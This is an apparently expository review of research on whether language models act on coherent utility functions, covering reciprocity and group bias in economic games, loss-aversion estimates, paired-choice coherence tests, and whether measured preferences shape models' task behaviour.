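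Four other games in the study tested punishment more directly. In each, the partner turned down 750 points each and left the choice to GPT-4. It could either take 200 points and give the partner 800, or punish the partner by leaving them with nothing and take a smaller amount itself (0, 50, 100 or 150, depending on the game). GPT-4 never punished the partner, even when that meant giving up only 50 points. This resembles GPT-4o's willingness to accept $1 in the ultimatum game. It also fits the suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that preference training gives less weight to retaliation, although that wouldn't explain why GPT-4 didn't reward kindness.

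The evidence for a strong concern with fairness is better. GPT-4 almost always chose 400 points each over giving up 25 points to give its partner 350 more, whereas people were notably more willing to make this sacrifice. When GPT-4 is behind, the fitted utility gives a slightly negative weight (−0.08) to the partner's payoff, compared with −0.01 for people. When it is ahead, the weight is 0.37, a little below the human 0.42, although Leng and Yuan describe both weights as larger than the human values. GPT-4's fairness therefore seems to be mostly a preference for equal payoffs over falling behind.

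These results are also hard to explain as simple imitation. Charness and Rabin's paper had been public for two decades, and GPT-4 may well have seen it in training, yet its answers were far from the human ones. On the utility reading, GPT-4 could have a preference for rewarding kindness but have misread the longer games. Asking GPT-4 which of its partner's options would have been better for GPT-4 itself would help to check this.

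### When the partner belongs to another group

Leng and Yuan also told GPT-4 that its partner belonged either to its own group or to another. It punished partners from another group in 67% of runs when punishing cost 50 points, 47% when it cost 100 and 60% when it cost 150, but still never when it cost 200. It never punished partners from its own group, whatever the cost.

The partner's act and the payoffs were identical in these games, so the difference came from what the prompt said about the partner. Human participants also treat outsiders more harshly in such experiments, so this behaviour isn't irrational by human standards. A utility function could include group membership, as the one Leng and Yuan fitted to these games does. But "punishes unkind acts" would then be a poor description of GPT-4, which didn't punish the same act when the prompt didn't mention groups.

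All three experiments used models from 2023, and newer ones may be better at following what a partner does. The more recent work by Han and colleagues suggests that roles still have large, sometimes unexpected effects. The models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* responded to who the partner was, not to what the partner had done.

A cleaner test on a current model would change only the reason for the partner's act. The prompt could say either that the partner chose to turn down 550 each or that a coin toss decided it. A player with Rabin's preferences should hold the act against the partner only if the partner chose it. The experimenter could then paraphrase both versions and change the model's role. If the model still responded differently to the two versions after paraphrasing, the difference would be hard to explain as sensitivity to particular words. If the difference also disappeared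 when the model played a saint, the reciprocity would seem to come from the character being played.

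## Loss aversion in gambles

A gamble with stated odds has no other player, so fairness and kindness can't explain a model's answer. The standard way to evaluate such a gamble is to calculate its average payoff, which models have been trained extensively to do. People often turn down gambles with a favourable average payoff, so a model that imitates people should turn them down too.

### The value of a gamble

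The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, not by the total wealth it leaves them with. In the version from 1992, the value of a change of x dollars is

v(x) = x^a for a gain, and v(x) = −λ · |x|^b for a loss.

The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If the exponents a and b are below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small chances. Tversky and Kahneman's classic estimates for people are 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for both exponents.

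Take an even chance of winning $100 or losing $60. With both exponents at 1 and ordinary probabilities, its value is

½ × 100 − ½ × λ × 60 = 50 − 30λ,

which is +20 at λ = 1 and −17.5 at λ = 2.25. The chooser is indifferent at λ = 100/60, or about 1.67.

The exponents matter when we compare studies. At even odds, the gain that just balances a loss of L is

G = (λ · L^b)^(1/a).

With the classic human estimates, a gain of about $25 offsets a $10 loss. If a and b differ, the ratio of the offsetting gain to the loss changes with the size of the stakes, so λ alone no longer measures how loss-averse the chooser is.

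### Reading λ from accepted and rejected gambles

An experimenter can offer many even-chance gambles with different gains G and losses L, and record which ones the model accepts. *Sparks of Rationality* fits a formula of this form to the answers:

log-odds of accepting = c + g · G − h · L.

The model accepts a gamble half the time when the right side is zero. If c is zero, these gambles lie on the line G = (h/g) · L, so λ is the line's slope, h/g. With g = 0.2 and h = 0.3, for example, λ is 1.5, and the model accepts half the time when the possible gain is $15 and the possible loss is $10.

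If c isn't zero, the gain required for the model to accept a gamble shifts by a fixed amount, whatever the size of the loss. With c = −1 and both g and h at 0.2, the line is G = L + 5. The slope is 1, so this model isn't loss-averse in the usual sense. But the required gain for a $10 loss is $15, so an experimenter who tested only $10 losses would conclude that λ was 1.5. For a $100 loss, the required gain is only $105.

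A quicker method fixes the gain and raises the loss until the model refuses the gamble. In an example from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the gain is $6, and a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5. Its λ is then between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is the midpoint, 1.35.

Gambles that contain only losses can't be used to estimate the loss-aversion parameter λ. In a choice between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, λ multiplies the value of both options. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that the effect of λ then can't be separated from how decisively the model chooses.

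### Nine models close to λ = 1

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) provides the broadest set of estimates. Marks and Vollberg gave nine chat models choices between a gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model played as 30 simulated participants, who differed only in the random selection and order of the gambles. Each participant made 90 choices. In a third of them, the sure amount was zero and the gamble was an even chance of a gain or a loss. The prompt asked for the option the model would prefer and didn't mention averages.

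The last column below applies the formula for G to the published estimates.

| Chooser | λ | Gain that balances a £10 loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.00 |
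| People (1992 estimate) | 2.25 | £25.10 |

A 2024 meta-analysis puts the human average a little lower, at 1.96, still well above every model. The two models with the most extreme estimates, Maverick and GPT-4o mini, are also the least informative. Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and 23% when it had the lower, and none of the fitted functions described its choices well. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that had the lower average payoff. For each of the other seven models, a gain of between £10 and just over £11 balances a £10 loss.

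Even that small premium may come from how the models treat ties rather than from loss aversion. When the gamble's average equalled the sure amount, most models took the sure amount. The closest unequal amounts in the experiment had a ratio of 10 to 9. With linear values, any λ between 1 and about 1.11 would therefore produce the same choices as accepting a gamble only when its average is above zero. Six of the nine estimates are in that range.

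Marks and Vollberg did not test people on these gambles, and people may be less loss-averse with a few pounds at stake than the benchmarks suggest. A human comparison group would help, but its members would have to behave quite unusually to match the models.

Kimi's λ also depended somewhat on how the gambles were presented. Estimated from all of Kimi's choices, λ was 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt, 1.18 when the prompt included Kimi's earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the gambles were in one list. A utility that depended only on payoffs shouldn't change in this way. GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.005 and 1.04 in all three formats, so the effect isn't general.

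Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally. A base model tested with slightly different wording also rated gains more intensely, so preference training probably isn't the only cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn this from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

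That would be imitating how people write rather than how they choose. But the preference for gains largely disappeared in the gambles, and the ratings didn't reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did.

### Reasoning and fear in Qwen3

*Sparks of Rationality* reports a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3. With reasoning switched on, its variants had a λ close to 1 and mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. But Qwen3 strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds, as people do. The experimenters had matched the two bets on average payoff, so calculating it gave no reason to prefer either. The model may show human-like preferences mainly when the options have equal average payoffs.

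The researchers then tried two ways of making Qwen3 fearful. When the prompt described fear, Qwen3 refused every gamble, so λ couldn't be estimated. With a control vector for fear instead, it still accepted some gambles but required a premium to risk any loss, like the model with c = −1 above. Frightened people become more cautious, but few would refuse every gamble however good the odds. As with the "selfish" players in the trust game, the prompt seems to have produced a stereotype of fear.

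### Earlier estimates and their problems

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) was an early attempt to measure λ in chat models. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo chose consistently enough to analyse. The others too often rejected a better sure amount while accepting a worse one. Both GPT-4 models were less loss-averse than people. However, the sample prompt stated the gamble's average payoff, which made it easy to choose on that basis. Ross and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the models had memorised the original studies.

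*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) used a similar design with Qwen-2.5-32B. It estimated λ at 1.54 with a neutral prompt and at 0.80 when the model played either a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. If a name really halved the model's loss aversion, that would be good evidence against a fixed utility for money.

The estimates don't support that conclusion, because the exponents changed too. With the neutral prompt they were 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, so by the formula for G, a gain of about 86 balances a loss of 100. A model that followed the fitted function would therefore accept a slightly unfavourable bet. Corazzini and colleagues say the model needs a gain about 1.5 times the loss, but this is true only for a loss of about 1, and their stakes ran from 20 to 200. For Joseph and Kelly, the same formula implies that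 a gain of about 10 balances a loss of 100. Hardly anyone would take that bet, and the model probably wouldn't either. The function fitted the loss and mixed gambles poorly in this condition (R² = 0.61), so the change in λ may come from the fitting.

The same paper had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game, and estimated its envy at 0.454 and its guilt at 0.542. Neither estimate is convincing. A player with an envy of 0.454 would refuse any offer below about 24% of the pot, but Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. The guilt estimate probably comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues used, which subtracts the average share offered from one. An offer of 46% gives 0.54, and Gemma offered between 46% and 48% when the players had names. That formula would assign the most guilt to a proposer who offered nothing. Gemma offered nearly half and accepted almost anything, much as GPT-4o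 did.

### The same choice in words and in symbols

Prospect theory also predicts that people take more risks when they face losses than when they face gains. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Each story gave the model a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points, so every option was worth half a point on average. One version of each story presented the points as gains, and the other as losses prevented or ground held against a threat.

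| Story | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The first three stories fit the prediction, the next two show little difference, and the last shows the opposite. Payne argues that a model reciting "people gamble more when they are losing" would have followed that rule in every story. This is a good argument against simple recitation, but the models may still have learned how people write about sport, war and careers, which is Payne's own explanation.

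Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. Of their 400 answers, 396 expressed indifference, whether the starting point was below zero or at zero. He concludes that the bias is in the language and disappears without it.

This conclusion goes too far, because the mathematical prompt defined the value of a change as the change itself and asked for the action with the highest expected value. That definition is a utility function with no loss aversion, so even a very loss-averse person who was good at maths would have given the same answer.

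The stories also differed in more than wording. In the gain version of the championship, the score is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and a coach who cares about winning has little reason to protect half a point. A utility function that includes winning the game would therefore predict different choices in the two versions, so the shift is not evidence against it. The shift does count against a function that depends only on how many points each option gains or saves.

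None of this measures λ, because no option combined a gain with a loss. Payne's results support a narrower conclusion about wording than the one he draws. When the averages are equal, the story can determine which option a model takes, even if the model has calculated the averages correctly. In the military stories, o3 calculated them correctly about 85% of the time.

When Payne made GPT-4o and o3 choose one of the mathematical options, they always took the certain half point. He interprets this as an aversion to variance, but the certain option was listed first, so they may have taken the first of several correct answers. Marks and Vollberg varied the order and still found that most models preferred the sure amount in a tie, which makes it more likely that some of the caution is real.

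A fairer comparison would present the $100 and $60 gamble in two prompts, one describing it as a coin toss and the other listing the outcomes as +100 and −60 with probability 0.5 each. Neither prompt would specify what the model should maximise.

### What a λ near 1 can show

If models copied the distribution of human choices, λ should be near 2. The newer estimates are strong evidence against that kind of imitation, at least for plain gambles with new amounts, but not against imitation of text in general. Textbooks and worked solutions teach readers to multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results, and a model that imitates them will also have a λ near 1.

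Further training on maths would strengthen the habit of calculating expected value. The trained model would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $60 because it had learned to solve such problems by expected value, here +$20, whether or not it valued money. A utility function that rises in proportion to money predicts the same choices, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ can't distinguish such a utility function from a learned habit of calculation.

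A λ near 2 would also be ambiguous if it were measured on famous gambles. Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks alongside the percentages of people who chose each option. A model could repeat the popular answers to those problems and still choose by average payoff in unfamiliar gambles.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could train two copies of one chat model. The first would be trained with automatic rewards on maths problems that don't involve money or gambling. The second would get the same amount of training on checkable tasks that involve no averages, such as sorting words. The researcher would then test the original model and both copies on famous and new gambles, each paraphrased several ways, and check separately that each model interpreted the payoffs correctly. Ideally, the original model's λ would be well above 1, because a λ near 1 would leave little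 room for a decrease.

| Explanation | New gambles | Famous gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies human choices | λ near 2 in all three models | λ near 2 in all three models |
| Recites known results | No stable λ | Human-like answers in all three models |
| Calculates averages from habit | λ moves towards 1 only after maths training | λ moves towards 1 only after maths training, unless the model recites |
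| Has a utility for money | λ about the same in all three models | The same λ as for new gambles |

If λ fell only in the copy trained on maths, practice at calculation would be the best explanation, because nothing in that training rewarded the model for gaining money. If λ stayed near 1 in all three copies, the researcher would need a case where the option with the higher average is the worse choice. Suppose the model manages a $100 budget and needs at least $50 to finish a job. The gamble still gains $20 on average, but half the time it leaves only $40. A model that routinely calculates the average and acts on it would accept the gamble, while one optimising for finishing the job would refuse, as would one imitating a careful manager.

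## Whether one utility function fits a model's choices across questions

The Fehr–Schmidt function can describe a model's offers in one game, and λ can describe its answers to one set of gambles. If the model acts on an internal utility, a function that fits some of its choices should also predict others. Economists first tested this with budget choices. In an early example, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues found that the choices were substantially consistent, with some effects of context. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues object in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that a handful of budgets covers only a narrow range of choices. They looked for a single utility function over hundreds of unrelated outcomes, and their results are the strongest behavioural evidence that models optimise a utility function.

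### Ranking 500 outcomes

The outcomes were short statements such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". In each prompt, the researchers gave a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ran each prompt ten times and showed the options in both orders. They tested 23 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

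They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from run to run around a mean μ with variance σ², following a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1), or 84%, of runs. The random-utility formula with a single λ has the same amount of noise everywhere, but here every outcome has its own.

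A utility function that gives each of 500 outcomes a mean and a variance has 1,000 parameters, while the outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about some of the pairs and tested the fitted function on held-out comparisons. The function was more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. Random choices would produce a cycle in one set out of four, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

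That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because many sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. For example, a kayak, lower poverty and an asteroid differ so much in value that choices among them are unlikely to form a cycle. Three outcomes of nearly equal value would be a harder test.

The fitted utilities also covered gambles, and the more capable the model, the closer the utility of a lottery came to the weighted average utility of its outcomes. For lotteries with stated odds, a habit of calculating averages could explain the result, as it could for a λ near 1. But the researchers found a similar trend when the model had to supply the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates. An imitator could also produce this pattern, since people who dislike a party's candidates usually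 don't want the party to win.

In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 36.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply outside the "A" or "B" format. It doesn't rule out imitation, because a painting that writers often praise would probably win the paired comparisons and also be named in an open answer.

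Some of the preferences are harder to trace to anything people write. From GPT-4o's choices between outcomes involving different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly, so it is unlikely to be reciting a stated opinion. However, the calculation can make a small difference look large. It fits a curve for each country,

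U(N) = a · ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. With a = 0.25, a gap of 0.58 is enough for a rate of ten, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3.

### What rewording changed

Mazeika and colleagues checked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for sensitivity to wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, changed capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They also relabelled the options and placed the question after long passages of code. The utilities under these versions correlated strongly with each other, which is some evidence for the utility reading, at least for these two models.

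Many choices can change when a question is reworded, even if the old and new utilities are highly correlated. Suppose rewording adds a random shift to each utility, and the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.3 times that of the utilities. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between the old and new utilities is about 0.96, but about 9% of pairs swap order. Outcomes with similar utilities swap most often, and a switching-point test would focus on those outcomes.

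The order of the options mattered when the preference was weak. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it always chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always chose the car. They conclude that models answer "A" every time to express indifference, and they average over both orders so that such answers count as a tie. This improved the fit for many models. But the same pattern would appear if a model had a habit of answering "A" that only a strong preference could overcome, so the improved fit doesn't show that these answers express indifference. Averaging also means that the coherence is in the combined answers to two prompts, while a user sees the answer to only one.

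*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports more than 1.2 million paired choices by five models in five deployment contexts. Changing the context shifted both the choices and the fitted utilities far more than paraphrasing the question, reordering the options or changing the temperature did. Each context may have suggested a somewhat different assistant, as the character reading would predict, or it may have changed what an outcome meant.

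A model's ranking of values may also depend on the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared how small open models ranked values such as honesty and privacy in short and long answers to everyday dilemmas. The two rankings correlated only weakly, and training after the base model modestly increased the agreement between them. However, they inferred the ranking in long answers from the order of the arguments, which may be a poor guide to what a model would choose.

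### Making an outcome better one step at a time

To test whether a preference holds when the preferred option gets better, Ajayi and colleagues took statements from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one feature. The instructions gave the example of going from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Each statement and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, with the original in the middle. Human reviewers sent 35 ladders back for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps ran from worse to better. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed the checks.

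Each model compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the options swapped half the time. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes the test, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48, below the fourth.

The comparison statement stays the same along the curve, so its utility does too. A random-utility model with constant noise therefore predicts that the win rate never falls if each step has a higher utility than the one before.

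The table shows the share of each model's 3,000 curves that never fell, for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so disagreement about which step is better doesn't explain most of the failures. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the better step 99% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed. Its preference for the better step often didn't carry over when it compared each step with something else.

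Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, Nano most of all, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models weren't reliably better. Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much older and smaller model, passed on 60.0% of its curves. This conflicts with the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them on the output of larger ones, which would complicate any comparison by size.

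### How serious the dips are

A curve fails the strict test if it dips even slightly at any of its six transitions. Across all the models, 59.5% of curves passed, which is the rate we would expect if dips occurred independently with a chance of about 8% at each transition. Ajayi and colleagues therefore used less strict measures too. They fitted the closest curve that never falls to each set of win rates, and it explained 93% of the variation on average. A statistical test also found a significant trend in 77.2% of curves, but this figure may be too high because they ran the models at temperature 0, where repeats of one prompt tend to give the same answer and so add little evidence.

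They also fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. It ranked a choice of the ladder statement above a choice of the comparison statement 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when they shuffled the steps, which shows that the models respond to the improvements.

We can use the 93% to estimate how bad a typical failure is. If we count every passing curve as a perfect fit, the failing ones must average about 83%. A curve of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, with one complete reversal, would score about 71%, so the typical failure seems milder than that. This estimate is rough, partly because the published measure appears to accept steady falls as well as steady rises.

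Even a perfect Thurstonian chooser could fail the strict test, because its noise can differ between outcomes. If the fourth step's mean utility exceeds the comparison statement's by 1, with a combined variance of 1, the fourth step wins 84% of the time. If the fifth step's mean utility exceeds it by 1.2, but with a combined variance of 2, the fifth step wins only 80% of the time. Under the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the win rate can therefore dip as mean utility rises, but it can't fall from above 50% to below 50%. Counting those falls would be a fairer test of their claim.

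The strict test can also be too easy to pass. If a model always prefers the comparison statement, all seven win rates are zero, and the curve passes even though the model hasn't responded to the ladder. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat. The trend test was significant for only 58% of its curves with reasoning and 63.5% without.

The results are a problem for the utility reading, but a smaller one than the pass rates suggest. The models behave as if better outcomes usually have higher utility, but their choices deviate from this pattern depending on which outcomes are compared. The experiment had no human comparison group, so the size of these deviations in people is unknown.

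The ladder failures don't favour accurate imitation either. If everyone in a crowd prefers each step to the one below it, anyone who prefers the fourth step to the comparison statement will also prefer the fifth, so the share choosing the ladder statement can't fall from one step to the next. A model that reproduced the crowd's choices perfectly would always pass. The dips look more like sensitivity to particular words, which could affect the choices of either an imitator or an optimiser.

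Ajayi and colleagues argue that the models' consistency reflects the distribution of their training text rather than coherent valuation. They base this on the pattern of failures: models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree, and best on "life and species". The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for each topic, since the experiment had only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species.

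### Preferences and mistakes in three games

A statement about poverty or a generator has no consequences for the model that chooses it. In a game, the same motives have to compete with each other, and a poor choice may come from bad planning rather than from odd preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both at once. Leaving out a scaling constant, their utility function is

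U = m · [(1 − a) · own + a · other] − q · |own − other| + e · environment,

where "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs. The parameter a measures altruism, from 0 (only the model's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the other player's does). The weights m, q and e cover money, equality and an environmental outcome that the prompt states in numbers.

Five further parameters describe how the model turns these preferences into actions: how reliably it picks the better action, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. Without these parameters, a short-sighted model could be mistaken for a selfish one.

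Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In the public goods game, a contribution costs the player money but raises the two players' total. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The models also took 15 one-off tests of their preferences, mostly choices about dividing money or paying to help the environment.

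Without a persona, the models looked very different in the tests and the games. In the tests, altruism was about one half, so they gave the other player's money roughly the same weight as their own. In every game it was close to zero. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and gives the other player 0.8. The contributor loses 0.5, so if only money matters, contributing raises utility when

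0.8a > 0.5(1 − a),

or when a is above about 0.38. The models' answers in the tests would predict full contributions, and their estimates from the games would predict none.

Bad planning can't explain the whole difference, because the models took more for themselves than the tests predicted even in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan. A single utility function over these outcomes therefore doesn't fit both kinds of question. The games may look more like textbook problems with a correct answer, but each game had only one wording, so we can't tell how much the description mattered. The weight on equality was near zero in both settings, which is surprising given how many even splits there were in dictator games.

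The fitted functions did better at predicting one game from another. Abels and colleagues used personas whose instructions specified what to care about. They used the preferences and decision errors estimated in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than those of an ideal planner who knew the persona's intended preferences. Estimates from the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two games.

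This is evidence of something stable across games, but both games used the same persona instructions, so the stable part may be the character's preferences or the way a model reads a particular instruction. Even with the same instructions, the estimates could differ a lot between games. When the persona cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

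### Two ways to ask what something is worth

Asking models for amounts of money is a more demanding test than asking them for choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results don't directly measure their own.

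Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B. The listed prices are $360 and $420, so flight A leaves the person $40 better off and flight B leaves them $80 better off. The price of B could therefore rise by $40 before the person became indifferent between the flights. Ford and colleagues also asked for this increase directly. If the answers came from a single utility function measured in dollars, the calculated and directly stated increases should agree on average.

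Depending on the model, the methods differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons and supported opposite choices in 2.1% to 12.5%. The researchers then assigned each item the dollar value that best fit the answers. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. For flights and apartments, one utility function is a decent approximation, though statistically it isn't exact.

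This matters for the character reading, because a simulated person should have consistent tastes too. The model could be simulating a different person each time, which the description allows, without that by itself explaining the failures. If every simulated person were consistent, and both questions led the model to simulate the same mixture of people, the averages would still agree. So either the question changes whom the model simulates, or the simulated tastes are inconsistent. Real people may do no better on these questions, but Ford and colleagues didn't test any. They also used only one wording for each kind of question.

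### What else would pass a coherence test

*Utility Engineering* includes evidence that a coherent utility function can belong to a character. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and asked it the same kind of forced-choice questions. The utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. As with the characters that Gemma-3-27B played, the ranking depended on the prompt, so a default chat model's ranking may belong to the Assistant character.

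Training a model to copy answers can also change its utilities. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizen assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B vote as six people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose "A" or "B" in the same proportions as the assembly. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. They present this as a way to rewrite a model's utilities, but it also trains the model to imitate simulated people.

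The convergence between models has a similar explanation. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. They regard the shared utilities as more than a bias in the data because the utilities are so structured, but the opinions expressed in text can be structured too. If nearly all writers prefer lower poverty to a kayak and a kayak to an asteroid, a model that follows their opinions will rank the three consistently.

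An imitator wouldn't always be coherent, though. Suppose the training text comes from three equally large groups, which rank three policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the writers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model that matched these proportions would have cyclic preferences, even though no writer does. The low rate of cycles is therefore evidence that models don't faithfully reproduce disagreements of this kind, but they could still be following a broad consensus or have settled on a single character.

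Running the full set of comparisons on base models would help to separate these possibilities, but *Utility Engineering* tested only chat models. Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5, and read its preferences from token probabilities. Only 10.1% of its curves passed the strict test, but token probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. A chat model that gives the same answer every time produces ties, which pass. On the softer measure, a curve that never falls explained 96.4% of the variation in the base model's win rates, slightly more than for the chat version of GLM-4.5. The ladder steps predicted individual choices less well for the base model than for the average model. Still, much of the smooth response to better outcomes seems to be present before any preference training.

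## Whether measured preferences drive behaviour, and what lies inside the network

Forced choices between pairs of outcomes show that chat models can rank outcomes consistently. The claim that they optimise a utility function requires more evidence, because a quantity that a model acts to raise should also affect what it does in tasks that aren't about preferences. Similarly, a dog show judge can rank fifty dogs consistently without wanting any of them, and to find out whether she wants one, we would have to look at what she does outside the judging, such as whether she tries to buy it.

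There is already some evidence that models' measured preferences don't match their behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) discusses a mismatch between the values models endorse and the choices they make in context, and notes that studies of this mismatch rely heavily on forced choices. In the games run by Abels and colleagues, models kept more for themselves than their answers to preference tests predicted. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, while the effect on the partner and the environment depended on the game and the model. But the models in those games were still choosing between payoffs. A harder test is to offer a model something it prefers as a reward for unrelated work.

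### Writing essays for a cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven chat models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences with the method Mazeika and colleagues used. Some outcomes were about saving people from various countries or religions, some were about saving animals, and the rest were political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. The utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

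Some of the rankings were disturbing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, which developers presumably didn't intend. If such rankings guided a model's work, users could get better or worse help without knowing why.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave each model matched pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the entries in each pair without seeing the promised outcomes, and could declare a tie.

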